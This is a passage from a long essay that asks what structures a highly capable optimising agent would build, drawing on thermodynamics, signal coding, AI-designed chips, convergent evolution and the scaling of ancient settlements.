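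Wright also found that the best use of a limited amount of matter is generally a very small, hot sphere. A single collector moved to a quarter of its distance from the star catches 16 times as much light and gets twice as hot. Each erasure then takes twice as much energy, so the collector can do eight times as many. Once a swarm catches all the light, moving it outwards helps, because a colder swarm gets more work from the light and needs less energy per erasure, but *Dyson Spheres* (2020) describes strongly diminishing returns. In the table, going from 300 K to 30 K takes 10,000 times the area and gives only ten times the erasures.

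The popular picture of thin, cold shells that fill a solar system therefore fits an agent that has matter to spare and wants as many erasures as possible from one star. If matter is scarce, or other stars are easy to reach, the agent would do better with something compact and hot. The resource balance principle implies that it should enlarge the swarm until another tonne of matter would be more useful elsewhere. We can't say where that point lies without knowing the agent's goal and options. But an agent using most of a star's energy would need something to collect it and a large surface to get rid of the heat. This follows from known physics, though we are only guessing that any agent could build on this scale.

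### Why parts repeat

A swarm would need an astronomical number of collectors, and making them alike would save effort because a design can be reused any number of times. Suppose an agent needs a million beams, each new design takes 1,000 units of effort, and each beam takes 10 units to make. If every beam had its own design, exactly suited to its load, each would take only 9 units to make. This would save a million units in making the beams, but designing them would take a billion.

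| Number of designs | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001,000 |
| 100 | 9,200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,009,000,000 |

The middle row assumes that a hundred sizes capture 90 per cent of the possible saving. On that assumption, making beams in a hundred standard sizes is better than making them all identical or making a million different ones. A visitor should therefore expect repeated parts in a range of sizes, as in a hardware shop.

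The weak point in the case for repetition is its assumption that design takes a lot of resources. If a very capable agent could design a beam for 0.01 units, building a million different beams would use the fewest resources, 9,010,000 units in total. So greater intelligence could lead to less repetition, at least in large structures that have to fit local conditions.

Copying gives an agent another reason to repeat a design. Omohundro said that Drexler's tabletop factory could build a copy of itself in about an hour. If each copy did the same, one factory would become nearly 17 million in a day. They would need 22 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, so a shortage of power would probably stop them before a shortage of instructions did. All the factories would share one design, so a description of them all would be hardly longer than a description of the first. That makes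 the result orderly, even if the factories go on to make 17 million different things.

Accuracy matters because mistakes accumulate. If each copy has a one per cent chance of introducing a fault that later copies inherit, about a fifth of the factories at the end of a chain of 24 copies will be faulty. Omohundro expected agents to store important data in several places and check it for errors. An agent could stop faults from spreading, and keep the factories alike, by checking each one against a master copy. Standard parts are also easier to test and replace, which would matter in a swarm that needed constant repair.

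Engineers' plans for tiny factories already use repeated parts. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a factory that is built from a basic production module, has workstations arranged in grids, and joins the blocks it makes into larger products. Because this is a human design, it is only modest evidence of what a much more capable agent would do. But the advantages of copying don't depend on atomically precise technology, and they apply generally to what an agent builds as a means to its goals. Unlike the argument for tiles, they don't require the agent to have the same preferences everywhere.

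### Spend the energy now or wait

All of this assumes the agent wants to use its energy soon. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that waiting might be better. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, because to aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer.

Sandberg and colleagues start from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. The background radiation in space is now about 3 K and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a final temperature of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule would then allow roughly 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. They calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy, could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could now. An agent that wanted to compute as much as possible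 would therefore collect its materials and stay inactive until the universe had cooled.

Sandberg and colleagues think a realistic computer that started up after a long dormancy would run at about 10⁻⁸ K, because at lower temperatures quantum effects would limit it instead of heat. It would have the resources of a supercluster of galaxies but would use about as much power as one large power station does today.

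Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument rests on confusing energy with negentropy, which is the gap between a system's actual entropy and the most it could have. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. Suppose an agent has a hot rock and a cold rock. It can run an engine between them until they are equally warm, using the work to erase bits and putting the resulting entropy into the cold rock. None of the entropy goes into the sky, so waiting for a colder sky wouldn't give the agent any more erasures from the rocks' temperature difference.

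Once the rocks are equally warm, the agent can only use the difference between them and the sky, and then patience does pay. For a store with heat capacity C and temperature T₀, under a sky at temperature T, the maximum number of erasures is

N = C/(k ln 2) × (T₀/T − 1 − ln(T₀/T))

If the store is ten times as hot as the sky, the part in brackets is 6.7. If the agent waits until the store is a hundred times as hot, that part is 94, so it gets 14 times as many erasures. But Bennett and colleagues show that even then the agent could do better than waiting idly by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using it as a new cold store. It could then keep computing without losing the later gain. They conclude that an agent has no reason to wait before it controls all the matter it can reach and has fully exploited it.

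The reply is convincing on the thermodynamics. Its argument also applies to agents that don't care about computation, such as one that wants to rearrange galaxies as art, because friction uses up negentropy just as errors do. It strengthens the prediction that agents would expand, since even lukewarm, inert matter would be worth taking as a place to store entropy.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog that discussed the reply, raised a more practical objection to waiting: much of the energy available now, most obviously starlight, will probably be impossible to recover later. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so an agent that could convert the rest into energy would lose very little by letting the star shine. No known technology can do this for ordinary matter on any useful scale. An agent that had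 to rely on fusion would lose much of its usable energy if it let the starlight go, so it would have good reason to build the swarm straight away.

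## When efficient or defended things look like noise

An agent that uses its resources well has reasons to repeat parts and build large radiators, and a visitor could notice both. But efficiency also gives it a reason to remove patterns from some things it makes, most obviously its messages.

Suppose its weather stations report sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each, and that no report depends on the one before. The plainest code uses two bits for each: 00, 01, 10 and 11. About 69 per cent of the bits are then 0s, so anyone who intercepts the stream can see that it isn't a series of coin tosses. A better code gives the common reports shorter codewords:

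sun 0, cloud 10, rain 110, snow 111

This takes 1.75 bits per report on average, and no code could do better. Half the bits are now 0s, and knowing the earlier bits doesn't help an eavesdropper guess the next one. The surplus of 0s that made the first stream recognisable also made it longer than necessary.

### The best radio signal resembles heat

Claude Shannon worked out the general theory of such codes in the 1940s. Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended one of its results to light and radio waves in *The Physical Limits of Communication* (*American Journal of Physics*, 2004), subtitled "Why any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from noise".

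They imagine a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. The sender can put the light inside it into any possible state. Each state stands for a message the sender and receiver have agreed on, and the sender hands over the tube. They ask how often the sender should use each state to convey the most information when the average energy per tube is limited.

Information and entropy have the same formula, so the sender should use the mix of states with the highest entropy for its energy. Light in a hot, closed box settles into this mix, which has a black-body spectrum. That is the spread of energy across frequencies that a perfect heat radiator gives off and that most stars roughly follow.

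The sender then opens one end of the tube, and the light carries all its information to the receiver. No other signal from a source of that size could carry more information with the same energy. If one could, running it backwards in time would trap it in the tube, which would then hold more information than the maximum.

A one-watt signal between a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, a metre apart, could carry 1.61 × 10²¹ bits a second. To anyone without the code, this signal would look like the glow of an object at about 86 K. Looking for patterns at particular frequencies wouldn't help, because any pattern would mean the code was wasting capacity.

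This is a strong result, but it applies fully only if the sender also encodes information in the direction of each photon, which most receivers can't measure. If the sender uses only timing, energy and polarisation, the maximum falls to 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, and the spectrum changes too:

with direction: intensity ∝ E³ ÷ (e^(E/T) − 1)

without direction: intensity ∝ E ÷ (e^(E/T) − 1)

Here E is the energy of a photon and T is the temperature in the same units. When E is small, the part in brackets is roughly E/T, so halving E cuts the first intensity to about a quarter and hardly changes the second. Lachmann and colleagues say the two are easy to tell apart. They also find that the second spectrum is best for a broadcast, when the sender doesn't know where its receivers are. A visitor who picked up an efficient broadcast might therefore be unable to read any of it but still see that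 its spectrum differed from an ordinary star's.

Lachmann and colleagues call their argument "only a thought experiment" and don't show how anyone could reach the limit. They also assume a channel without noise, but on a real channel the sender has to add some redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. The result concerns only the signal. The transmitter still needs a power supply and a way to aim the beam, and a visitor could find those without understanding the message.

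### Hiding from a rival

The efficient features that Omohundro predicted, such as a compact layout, suit an agent without enemies. In *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, Omohundro also lists low redundancy and transparent encodings, and says such a system would be "very vulnerable in conflict".

Omohundro thinks that conflict between very capable agents would mostly be about information. If someone fires a projectile at you and you see it coming and can respond, you can catch it and keep its matter and energy. He calls this "Not an attack! A gift!" An attacker therefore has to know something the defender doesn't, or exploit some structure it has worked out in the defender.

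A threatened agent should therefore be hard to read. Omohundro expects it to make its physical form difficult to sense and store, to act quickly and unpredictably, and to look for methods that use few of its own resources but a great deal of the attacker's memory and computing power. For example, an agent with a million two-position parts could set them all using a scrambling program and a secret 256-bit key. The agent would have to remember only the program and the key, while a spy would have to record a million bits, and the record would become useless as soon as the agent changed the key.

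A system like this would be designed to look random. Whether an agent would build one depends on its having rivals. Omohundro also argues that conflict wastes both sides' resources, which gives rivals a reason to make peace. He says they could do so by showing each other their programs, with proofs of how they will behave, and by accepting limited surveillance. Agents that agreed to this could no longer hide everything. An agent that controlled its whole planet would have no nearby rivals to hide from, though it might still worry about distant ones.

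Concealment also uses extra energy, because fast movements usually waste more than slow ones. A defended system would tend to give off more heat for the same amount of work. Random-looking defences are therefore most likely while several agents of similar strength are competing, and less likely once one of them has won.

### Encrypting energy

Omohundro suggested that an agent could encrypt its energy. An agent can use free energy only if it knows where the energy is and what form it takes. If an agent scrambled its energy store with a secret key, he argued, the store would look like useless heat to an attacker, but the agent could unscramble and use it.

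In *Energy encryption*, a blog post about one of Omohundro's talks, Linksvayer wrote that this "sounds neat but seems impossible". Nick Hay described in the comments how it might work. An engine can run on the difference between a box of hot gas and a box of cold gas, but not on the lukewarm gas you get by mixing them. Hay proposed dividing the gas into cubes so small that nobody could test a cube's temperature without making it lukewarm. The owner then shuffles the hot and cold cubes into an order that depends on the key. To everyone else the gas behaves as if it were lukewarm, but the owner can use the key to sort the cubes and run the engine.

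Another commenter, Arthur B., at first suspected that the unscrambling would defeat the purpose, because a cipher has to change so many bits. He then realised that a reversible computer could run the cipher without erasing any bits. So the scheme doesn't seem to break any law of thermodynamics.

Such a store would be extremely hard to build, however. An attacker with ideal instruments could test each cube, record the answer as one bit and later erase the bit. Erasing it would take at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, so testing a cube would be worthwhile if the cube could supply much more work than that. To prevent this, a store of one kilowatt-hour would need more than 10²⁷ cubes.

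Hay suggested cubes one nanometre wide. At ordinary pressure, a cube of gas that size contains a fortieth of a molecule on average, so the store would have to be much denser, like a liquid or a solid. But heat crosses a nanometre of water in roughly ten trillionths of a second. Unless the cubes were almost perfectly insulated, the store really would be lukewarm long before anyone attacked it. "Impossible" is probably too strong, but nobody in the discussion offered a workable design.

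Even a working version might not protect much. One commenter asked Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who also works on nanotechnology. Merkle thought an agent could lock up some energy this way, but an attacker could still gather the hydrogen atoms and fuse them. Suppose the store contains a kilogram of hydrogen at 400 K and another at 300 K. An ideal engine would get about 70 kilojoules from the temperature difference, whereas fusing the two kilograms into helium would release about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ joules. The key would protect less than a ten-billionth of the energy from an attacker with fusion.

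Gordon Mohr, also in the comments, suggested a simpler defence, which is a credible threat to destroy the store rather than let anyone take it. Carl Shulman worked through an example in which booby traps could destroy 25 per cent of the defender's reserves, and the attacker would lose the equivalent of another 5 per cent by fighting. That would leave the attacker with a net gain of 70 per cent, so it should prefer a deal in which the defender gradually hands over 71 per cent. In this case the defender doesn't have to disguise anything, so a booby-trapped fuel tank can still be recognisable as a fuel tank.

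### Circuits that no engineer would draw

An agent with nothing to hide might still build things that look like noise to us, because automatic search can find designs that people wouldn't think of. In the classic case, from 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip with logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits, and he limited the circuit to 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

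Thompson started with 50 random strings, tried each on the real chip, and bred the best ones with occasional random changes. After several thousand generations he had a circuit that did the job almost perfectly, without the clock that engineers normally use to keep such circuits in step. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values. The circuit apparently relied on subtle electrical effects in that piece of silicon, and the same string worked less well on another part of the chip.

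Radio chips are the best-known recent example. They contain metal structures whose shapes determine how signals pass through them, and engineers usually start from a few familiar shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton trained a neural network to predict how any given shape would affect signals, then used it to search for shapes that met a specification. The group published the system in December 2024, and Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that it designs in hours what would take people weeks. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta calls the structures "complex" and says they "look random shaped". *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) describes later work in which an AI system also chooses the circuit type for power amplifiers operating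 at 30 to 120 gigahertz.

*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a method from the University of Southern California that doesn't use a neural network. Vinay Chenna's program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts with a simple shape such as a spiral. It then repeatedly adds or removes metal at a random pixel, simulates the circuit, and keeps the change only if it helps. After thousands of trials, the layout looks like a QR code. A commercial factory has made the chips, and they work, but neither Chenna nor his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, can explain why the shapes are better than what Hashemi could design after nearly 30 years in the field.

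AI can also produce recognisable designs. Nagulu (2026), in *TACS-RF*, had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 design a transmitter for 240 to 251 gigahertz using the industry's standard software, with some human direction. It produced a chain of parts that any radio engineer could name, including an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna, presumably because the model was trained on what engineers have written, whereas Chenna's program uses only the simulator's results. According to Electronics For You, a trade magazine, the Princeton researchers have also developed a framework that lets engineers give up some performance for a layout that is easier to interpret.

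### Unfamiliar or random?

A design can be unfamiliar to engineers without being disorderly. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) provide a good example in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. The detectors they studied measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser light that has travelled along different paths. At LIGO, an American observatory, these paths are four kilometres long.

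Krenn and colleagues' program began with a simulated grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, with up to several hundred adjustable settings, and improved it. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, even when Voyager's own settings were optimised for the same signals. Nobody has built any of these designs, but in simulation the best general-purpose one was up to 4.2 times as sensitive as Voyager, and the best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was up to 5.3 times as sensitive.

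The raw designs were far too complicated to use. After the program removed every part that made little difference, including most of the lasers, the physicists could work out how several of the designs functioned. Most of those they examined have an L shape with a laser feeding each arm from the side. The general-purpose one uses two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. A physicist who has read the explanation would recognise this layout at once.

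However, simplifying the neutron-star design halved its sensitivity. Krenn and colleagues accepted the loss because they wanted to understand the detector. An agent that only wanted to detect neutron stars would keep the more complicated design, so this is some evidence that capable agents would build things that look messier than ours.

For parts that nobody can explain, compressibility offers a rough test. Pita Ruiz, Dalvand and Ménard (2025), in *Integrated Silicon Nitride Devices via Inverse Design*, used a search program to design tiny parts that sort light on a chip. They note that most structures of this kind have no regular or repeating pattern. One of their parts, which separates four colours, is 24 micrometres square. At 20 nanometres per pixel, a black-and-white scan of it would contain 1.44 million pixels, and a truly random image of that size would take 1.44 million bits to store.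 But the program ruled out details narrower than 120 or 160 nanometres, depending on the part, so that the parts could be manufactured. The pattern therefore consists of patches at least six pixels wide. Most pixels match their neighbours, so even simple compression would make the file much smaller.

A second test is to compare copies. Pita Ruiz and colleagues made three of these colour sorters and found that they performed almost identically, even though an etching error had shifted all four colours in each copy by about 19 nanometres from the intended wavelengths.

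One of Chenna's radio parts has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts, so specifying one takes at most 1,076 bits, about as much as 135 characters of plain text. If a factory made a million copies, describing each separately would take more than a billion bits, but describing one and adding "a million times" would take about 1,100. A visitor might well take a single part for noise, but not two identical ones.

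An efficient sender avoids repeating a message, because the receiver learns nothing new from a second copy. But a second copy of a good machine can be as useful as the first, so the argument of Lachmann and colleagues doesn't extend easily from signals to machinery. For example, the contents of an agent's computer memory might look perfectly random, but the agent would have good reason to store them in billions of identical memory cells.

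### Ordinary parts around the strange ones

The strange designs also have ordinary surroundings. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* describes optical parts about 500 times smaller than conventional ones, with irregular patterns of holes and ridges. But *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that light enters and leaves one such part, only five micrometres square, through plain strips one micrometre wide. The Princeton chips combine their odd metal shapes with standard electronic circuits. *Top-Metal-Only RFIC Retargeting* describes a quick way to adapt a radio chip to a new specification by changing only the top layer of metal. The layers below, which define the transistors, stay the same. Somebody looking through a microscope would see small irregular patches on an otherwise quite regular chip.

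Part of this regularity arose because several of these teams built manufacturing limits into their searches, to get designs that existing factories could make. An agent that designed its own factories could drop those limits and search for the best design of a whole machine, including its power supply and cooling. Standard connectors would then remain only where separately made pieces had to fit together, and the irregular patches could become much larger.

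The hardest case for a visitor would be an agent that used Thompson's method everywhere and fitted each part to the quirks of its own piece of material. No two parts would be alike, so neither compression nor comparison would reveal much, although the machines would still have to take in energy and get rid of heat. The agent would do this only if the better performance justified a separate search for every part. It would also have to repeat the search whenever a part broke, because a copy of the old design might not work in the new piece of material.

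## Evidence from evolution and human history

Living things and human societies let us check how often separate optimising processes arrive at the same designs. Natural selection has shaped many lineages for hundreds of millions of years without a plan, and people in Eurasia and the Americas built towns for thousands of years without knowing about each other.

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" and replaying it. He thought the living world would turn out utterly different, because evolution depends on accidents such as which mutation happens first. Biologists call this contingency. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, used much of the same evidence to argue for the importance of convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence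 in the gene expression*, a 2026 paper about fish, Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that follows a predictable path downhill and always ends up in the ocean.

### Eyes, wings and streamlined bodies

Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a light-sensitive sheet at the back of a dark chamber. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light-sensing organs. To form an image, an eye has to send light from each direction to a different place, and there are only a few ways to do that. But the details differ, and human eyes have a blind spot where the nerve fibres, which run in front of the light-sensitive cells, leave through a gap in them, while octopus eyes have none because the fibres run behind the cells.

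Dolphins, tuna and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) all have streamlined bodies, because a fast swimmer wastes less energy if water flows smoothly past it. But while a tuna beats its tail from side to side, a dolphin beats its tail up and down because it descends from land mammals, whose spines bend up and down when they run.

Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and their wings have quite different structures. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) ask whether flight is one adaptation that evolved three times or three adaptations for the same task. They conclude that this distinction is arbitrary at some level.

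Woodpeckers and aye-ayes both get grubs out of dead wood, but with different equipment. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and reaches in with a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws with chisel-like teeth and reaches in with a long, flexible finger. Someone who knew there was food inside the wood could have predicted an animal with something to make holes and something to put in them, but would have needed to know the animal's ancestry to predict a beak or a finger.

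Long lists of convergent features don't tell us how likely convergence is. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators lived in similar conditions and never evolved them, so the share that did could be 80 per cent or 1 per cent. It would be just as easy to list animals that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus. New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats, ended up with flightless moas, carnivorous parrots and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos says of these lists of convergent and one-off cases, "It's not useful just to keep adding to the two lists."

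Structures that seem to have evolved independently may have a partly shared origin. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, note that related genes help to control eye development in vertebrates, octopuses, insects and jellyfish. Some biologists think this is because the animals' common ancestor already had a simpler structure. If so, the camera eye is weaker evidence about what an unrelated builder would make.

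### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Lenski has tested Gould's idea directly. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can restart any population from an earlier point.

After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations grew faster than their ancestor and had larger cells. Most had reached very similar levels of fitness (how well they competed in these conditions). Many genes had mutated in several populations, but rarely at exactly the same place.

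The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to use it and grew several-fold. Minnich and Hovde (2025), who criticise the usual interpretation, agree in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no other citrate users have arisen in the experiment since.

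One explanation for citrate use was a single very rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. To test this, Blount and colleagues restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change must have made it more likely.

*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) explains part of what happened. A DNA rearrangement switched on a citrate transporter that the cells had not previously used when oxygen was present. The cells had already adapted to acetate, a waste product of glucose use, and this had changed their metabolism so that using citrate was slightly beneficial instead of harmful. Beneficial mutations with large effects had also become rarer, so the first weak citrate users had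 time to improve before better glucose users could displace them.

However, other researchers have obtained citrate users by selecting for that ability intensely and for a long time, so the outcome is rare under Lenski's conditions but possible under others. Even so, someone who had watched all twelve flasks for 30,000 generations could have predicted better growth on glucose without foreseeing citrate use, the biggest change in the experiment. A forecast of what an unknown agent will build has the same weakness, because one unusual invention could change which structures are worth building.

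Different histories don't always have lasting effects. In another experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them maltose instead of glucose. Their fitness varied greatly at first, but after another 1,000 generations most of the variation had gone.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of evolution in 17 species. Separate populations usually changed in broadly the same direction. They differed more in particular traits than in overall fitness, and most in their genes. Closely related populations tended to converge more than distantly related ones.

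A newer experiment fits this pattern. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, followed ten populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations, under the same conditions as an earlier experiment with budding yeast. Both species became fitter. Separate populations of fission yeast often changed in the same genes, but these differed from the genes that had repeatedly changed in budding yeast, even though the two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes.

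*Beyond fixation* (2026) argues more strongly against contingency. When researchers moved populations from one kind of selection to another, the populations became genetically similar to those that had long lived under the new kind. But all the replicates drew on the same pool of existing genetic variants, so this is mainly evidence about optimisers that start with the same parts.

### When more requirements leave fewer designs

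Jiang and colleagues used a simple model to show that complicated things can converge more than simple ones, even though they have more ways to differ.

Suppose a machine has two dials, x and y, whose settings must add up to 10. One builder might choose 3 and 7, and another 6 and 4. If x − y must also equal 2, both builders have to choose 6 and 4.

In the model, the dials are the activity levels of 50 genes that control development, and the requirements are traits with particular ideal values. The equation is

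CX = z

where X is the list of activity levels, z is the list of ideal traits, and C records how strongly each gene affects each trait. With five traits and 50 genes, there is normally a 45-dimensional space of solutions, so separate lineages can end up far apart. With 50 traits, there is at most one solution in general. When Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 lineages from different starting points, the lineages ended up more alike as the number of selected traits increased.

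The result depends on the genes having fixed effects. When Jiang and colleagues let those effects evolve too, the lineages differed more. It is therefore hard to say whether more capable agents would build more similar things. They might require each machine to do more, which would rule out some designs, but they could also invent new components, which would make others possible.

### A slime mould and the Tokyo railways

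Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, compared a human-built network with one that grew without a planner. They arranged 36 pieces of food in a dish to match the positions of cities around Tokyo, and put the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no brain, where Tokyo would be. It first spread over most of the available space, and within about a day it had thinned out into a network of tubes connecting the food.

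In some runs, Tero and colleagues shone light on the places that represented mountains and lakes, because the slime mould avoids bright light. They then compared its networks with the actual railways. The lengths and distances in this table are relative to the shortest network that could connect all the cities.

| Measure | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the network | 1.8 | 1.75 |
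| Average distance between cities along the network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 14% with light, 20% without |

The shortest possible network has no loops, so any broken link disconnects part of it. Extra links make journeys shorter and breakdowns less serious, but they take more material. The slime mould and the railway engineers arrived at a similar compromise, although the railways were more resilient.

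The slime mould can do this without information about the whole map because tubes that carry a lot of fluid get wider and tubes that carry little shrink. Tero and colleagues modelled the process with one equation for each tube:

rate of change of D = f(Q) − D

D is how easily fluid can flow through the tube, Q is the amount flowing, and f rises from 0 towards 1 as the flow increases. With suitable settings, the model produced a network very like Tokyo's. With other settings, it produced networks that had equally short journeys but were more resilient for their length than the railways or the slime mould's networks. So the railways and the slime mould hadn't both arrived at a single best design.

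The experiment also used city locations that people had already chosen, which made it easier for the slime mould to produce a similar network. Its networks varied from run to run, so you couldn't have used one to predict exactly which cities the next would connect directly. Still, the experiment is some evidence that networks with different purposes can have a similar overall form, since a slime mould moves nutrients and a railway moves passengers.

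### Farming, writing and the missing carts

People invented farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico. They grew crops that suited local conditions, such as wheat, rice, taro or maize. Humans had existed for roughly 300,000 years, yet farming began in all these places within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests a shared cause. A warmer and more stable climate probably made farming worthwhile in many places at once.

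Writing arose separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. The scripts look very different, but all three came to combine signs for words with signs for sounds. The Inca, who ruled about ten million people, kept records on knotted cords instead. A visitor could have correctly predicted that a state this large kept records, yet missed them by looking only for marks on a flat surface.

People often cite pyramids as an example of convergence because they are striking. The Great Pyramid in Egypt is a tomb, while the large pyramids of ancient Mexico mostly supported temples and came more than two thousand years later. A pyramid is a sensible shape for a tall structure made only of stone, earth and brick, because a wide base keeps it stable.

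The wheel is a good counter-example. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with working wheels, so the idea was available. Yet nobody in the Americas seems to have used wheeled vehicles before Europeans arrived, and the Inca ran a vast road system without them. The usual explanation is that the Americas had no animals suitable for pulling carts, since American horses had died out and llamas are too small. This is plausible but incomplete, because people can push wheelbarrows. China had wheelbarrows about a thousand years before they became common in Europe, so even a simple, useful device can take a long time to appear.

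A European in 1400 would probably have assumed that any large civilisation had carts. That assumption depended on oxen and horses, which were so familiar that they would have been easy to overlook.

### Towns that get denser as they grow

Archaeologists have also looked for convergence in numbers, where striking examples are less likely to mislead. Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues (2014), in *The Pre-History of Urban Scaling*, set out a theory of how much land a settlement should occupy. People benefit from meeting each other, and how many others each person meets depends on the density, which is the population N divided by the area A. But walking across the settlement takes effort, in proportion to its width, or roughly the square root of A. If the benefit and the effort balance, then

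√A ∝ N/A, so A ∝ N^(2/3)

With an exponent of 2/3, a settlement with twice as many people covers only 59 per cent more land. Larger towns also need streets. If the street space per person is proportional to the average distance between people, the exponent for the built-up area rises to 5/6, so twice as many people need 78 per cent more land.

*Settlement scaling and increasing returns in an ancient society* (Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues, 2015) tested this on more than 1,500 settlements in the Basin of Mexico, where Mexico City now stands. Cities there developed independently of those in Europe and Asia. The exponents for the four main periods before the Spanish conquest were 0.71, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.76. The second is slightly below the predicted range of 0.67 to 0.83, but its margin of error overlaps it. For towns in the same region in 1960, the exponent was 0.64.

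The theory also predicts that larger populations produce more per person, as they do in modern cities. Total output should grow with an exponent of 7/6, or about 1.17. Ortman and colleagues found an exponent of 1.18 for the volume of monuments that people built each year, though with a margin of error from 1.03 to 1.33. Average house size should grow with an exponent of about 0.17, and they found 0.19.

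Their method of measuring population has a problem. Where no buildings survived, surveyors had estimated a site's population by multiplying its area by a density inferred from the amount of broken pottery. Random errors in these densities would push the exponent for area below 1 even if large towns were no denser than small ones. Ortman and colleagues checked the estimates against house counts where they could. Ortman, Lobo and Smith (2020), in *Cities*, also report exponents of 0.63 to 0.66 for four other ancient American regions where archaeologists had counted houses directly.

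Their wider comparison includes some clear failures:

| Settlements | Exponent for area |
|---|---|
| Chifeng, northern China, 6000 BCE to 1100 CE | 0.64 |
| Roman Empire | 0.65 |
| Medieval Europe, about 1300 | 0.71 |
| Basin of Mexico, towns | 0.81 |
| Basin of Mexico, dispersed settlements | 1.02 |
| Classic Maya | 1.47 |
| Western Europe, 2015 | 0.78 |
| India, 2015 | 1.10 |
| East Africa, 2015 | 1.38 |

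An exponent above 1 means that larger settlements are less dense. Ortman, Lobo and Smith suggest that the ancient exceptions had farmland between the houses, so the boundaries enclosed far more than the area where people met every day. Hutson, Chase and colleagues (2023), in *Settlement Scaling in the Northern Maya Lowlands*, doubt this explanation because many of the Maya sites in an earlier sample were too crowded for farmland between the houses. In their own sample of 48 northern Maya sites, the exponent was 0.99, so large and small settlements were about equally dense.

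The result can also depend heavily on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Goff's *Urban Scaling Reconsidered* describes a 2017 study that tried about 5,000 definitions of a French city and got exponents for area from 0.33 to 1.29. If researchers can blame any failure on the boundary, the theory is hard to test. The ancient cases have less of this problem because most people lived and worked within the same walkable area, but the Maya results show that the pattern isn't universal even there.

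Urban scaling also took time to appear. In *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, Chelazzi and Lawrence (2026) measured 1,852 buildings from 80 sites and compared house size with settlement area. The theory predicts an exponent of about 0.25. They found no significant relationship in the Neolithic or the Copper Age, then exponents of 0.25 in the Bronze Age and 0.24 in the Iron Age. The Copper Age sample consists mostly of small villages, so the exact timing is uncertain. More than half of the variation in house size was between sites rather than within them, and Chelazzi and Lawrence attribute much of this to local factors such as building traditions and materials.

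Public works can also vary with population. In *Settlement scaling theory, aqueducts, and the Roman Empire*, Hanson and colleagues (2026) found a systematic relationship between the size of Roman cities and the capacity of their aqueducts.

### How far this applies to other agents

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people everywhere need food and shelter, so most of these cases show what optimisers with similar aims produce from different starting points. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with different aims, and among these cases only the comparison between the slime mould and the railways comes close to testing it.

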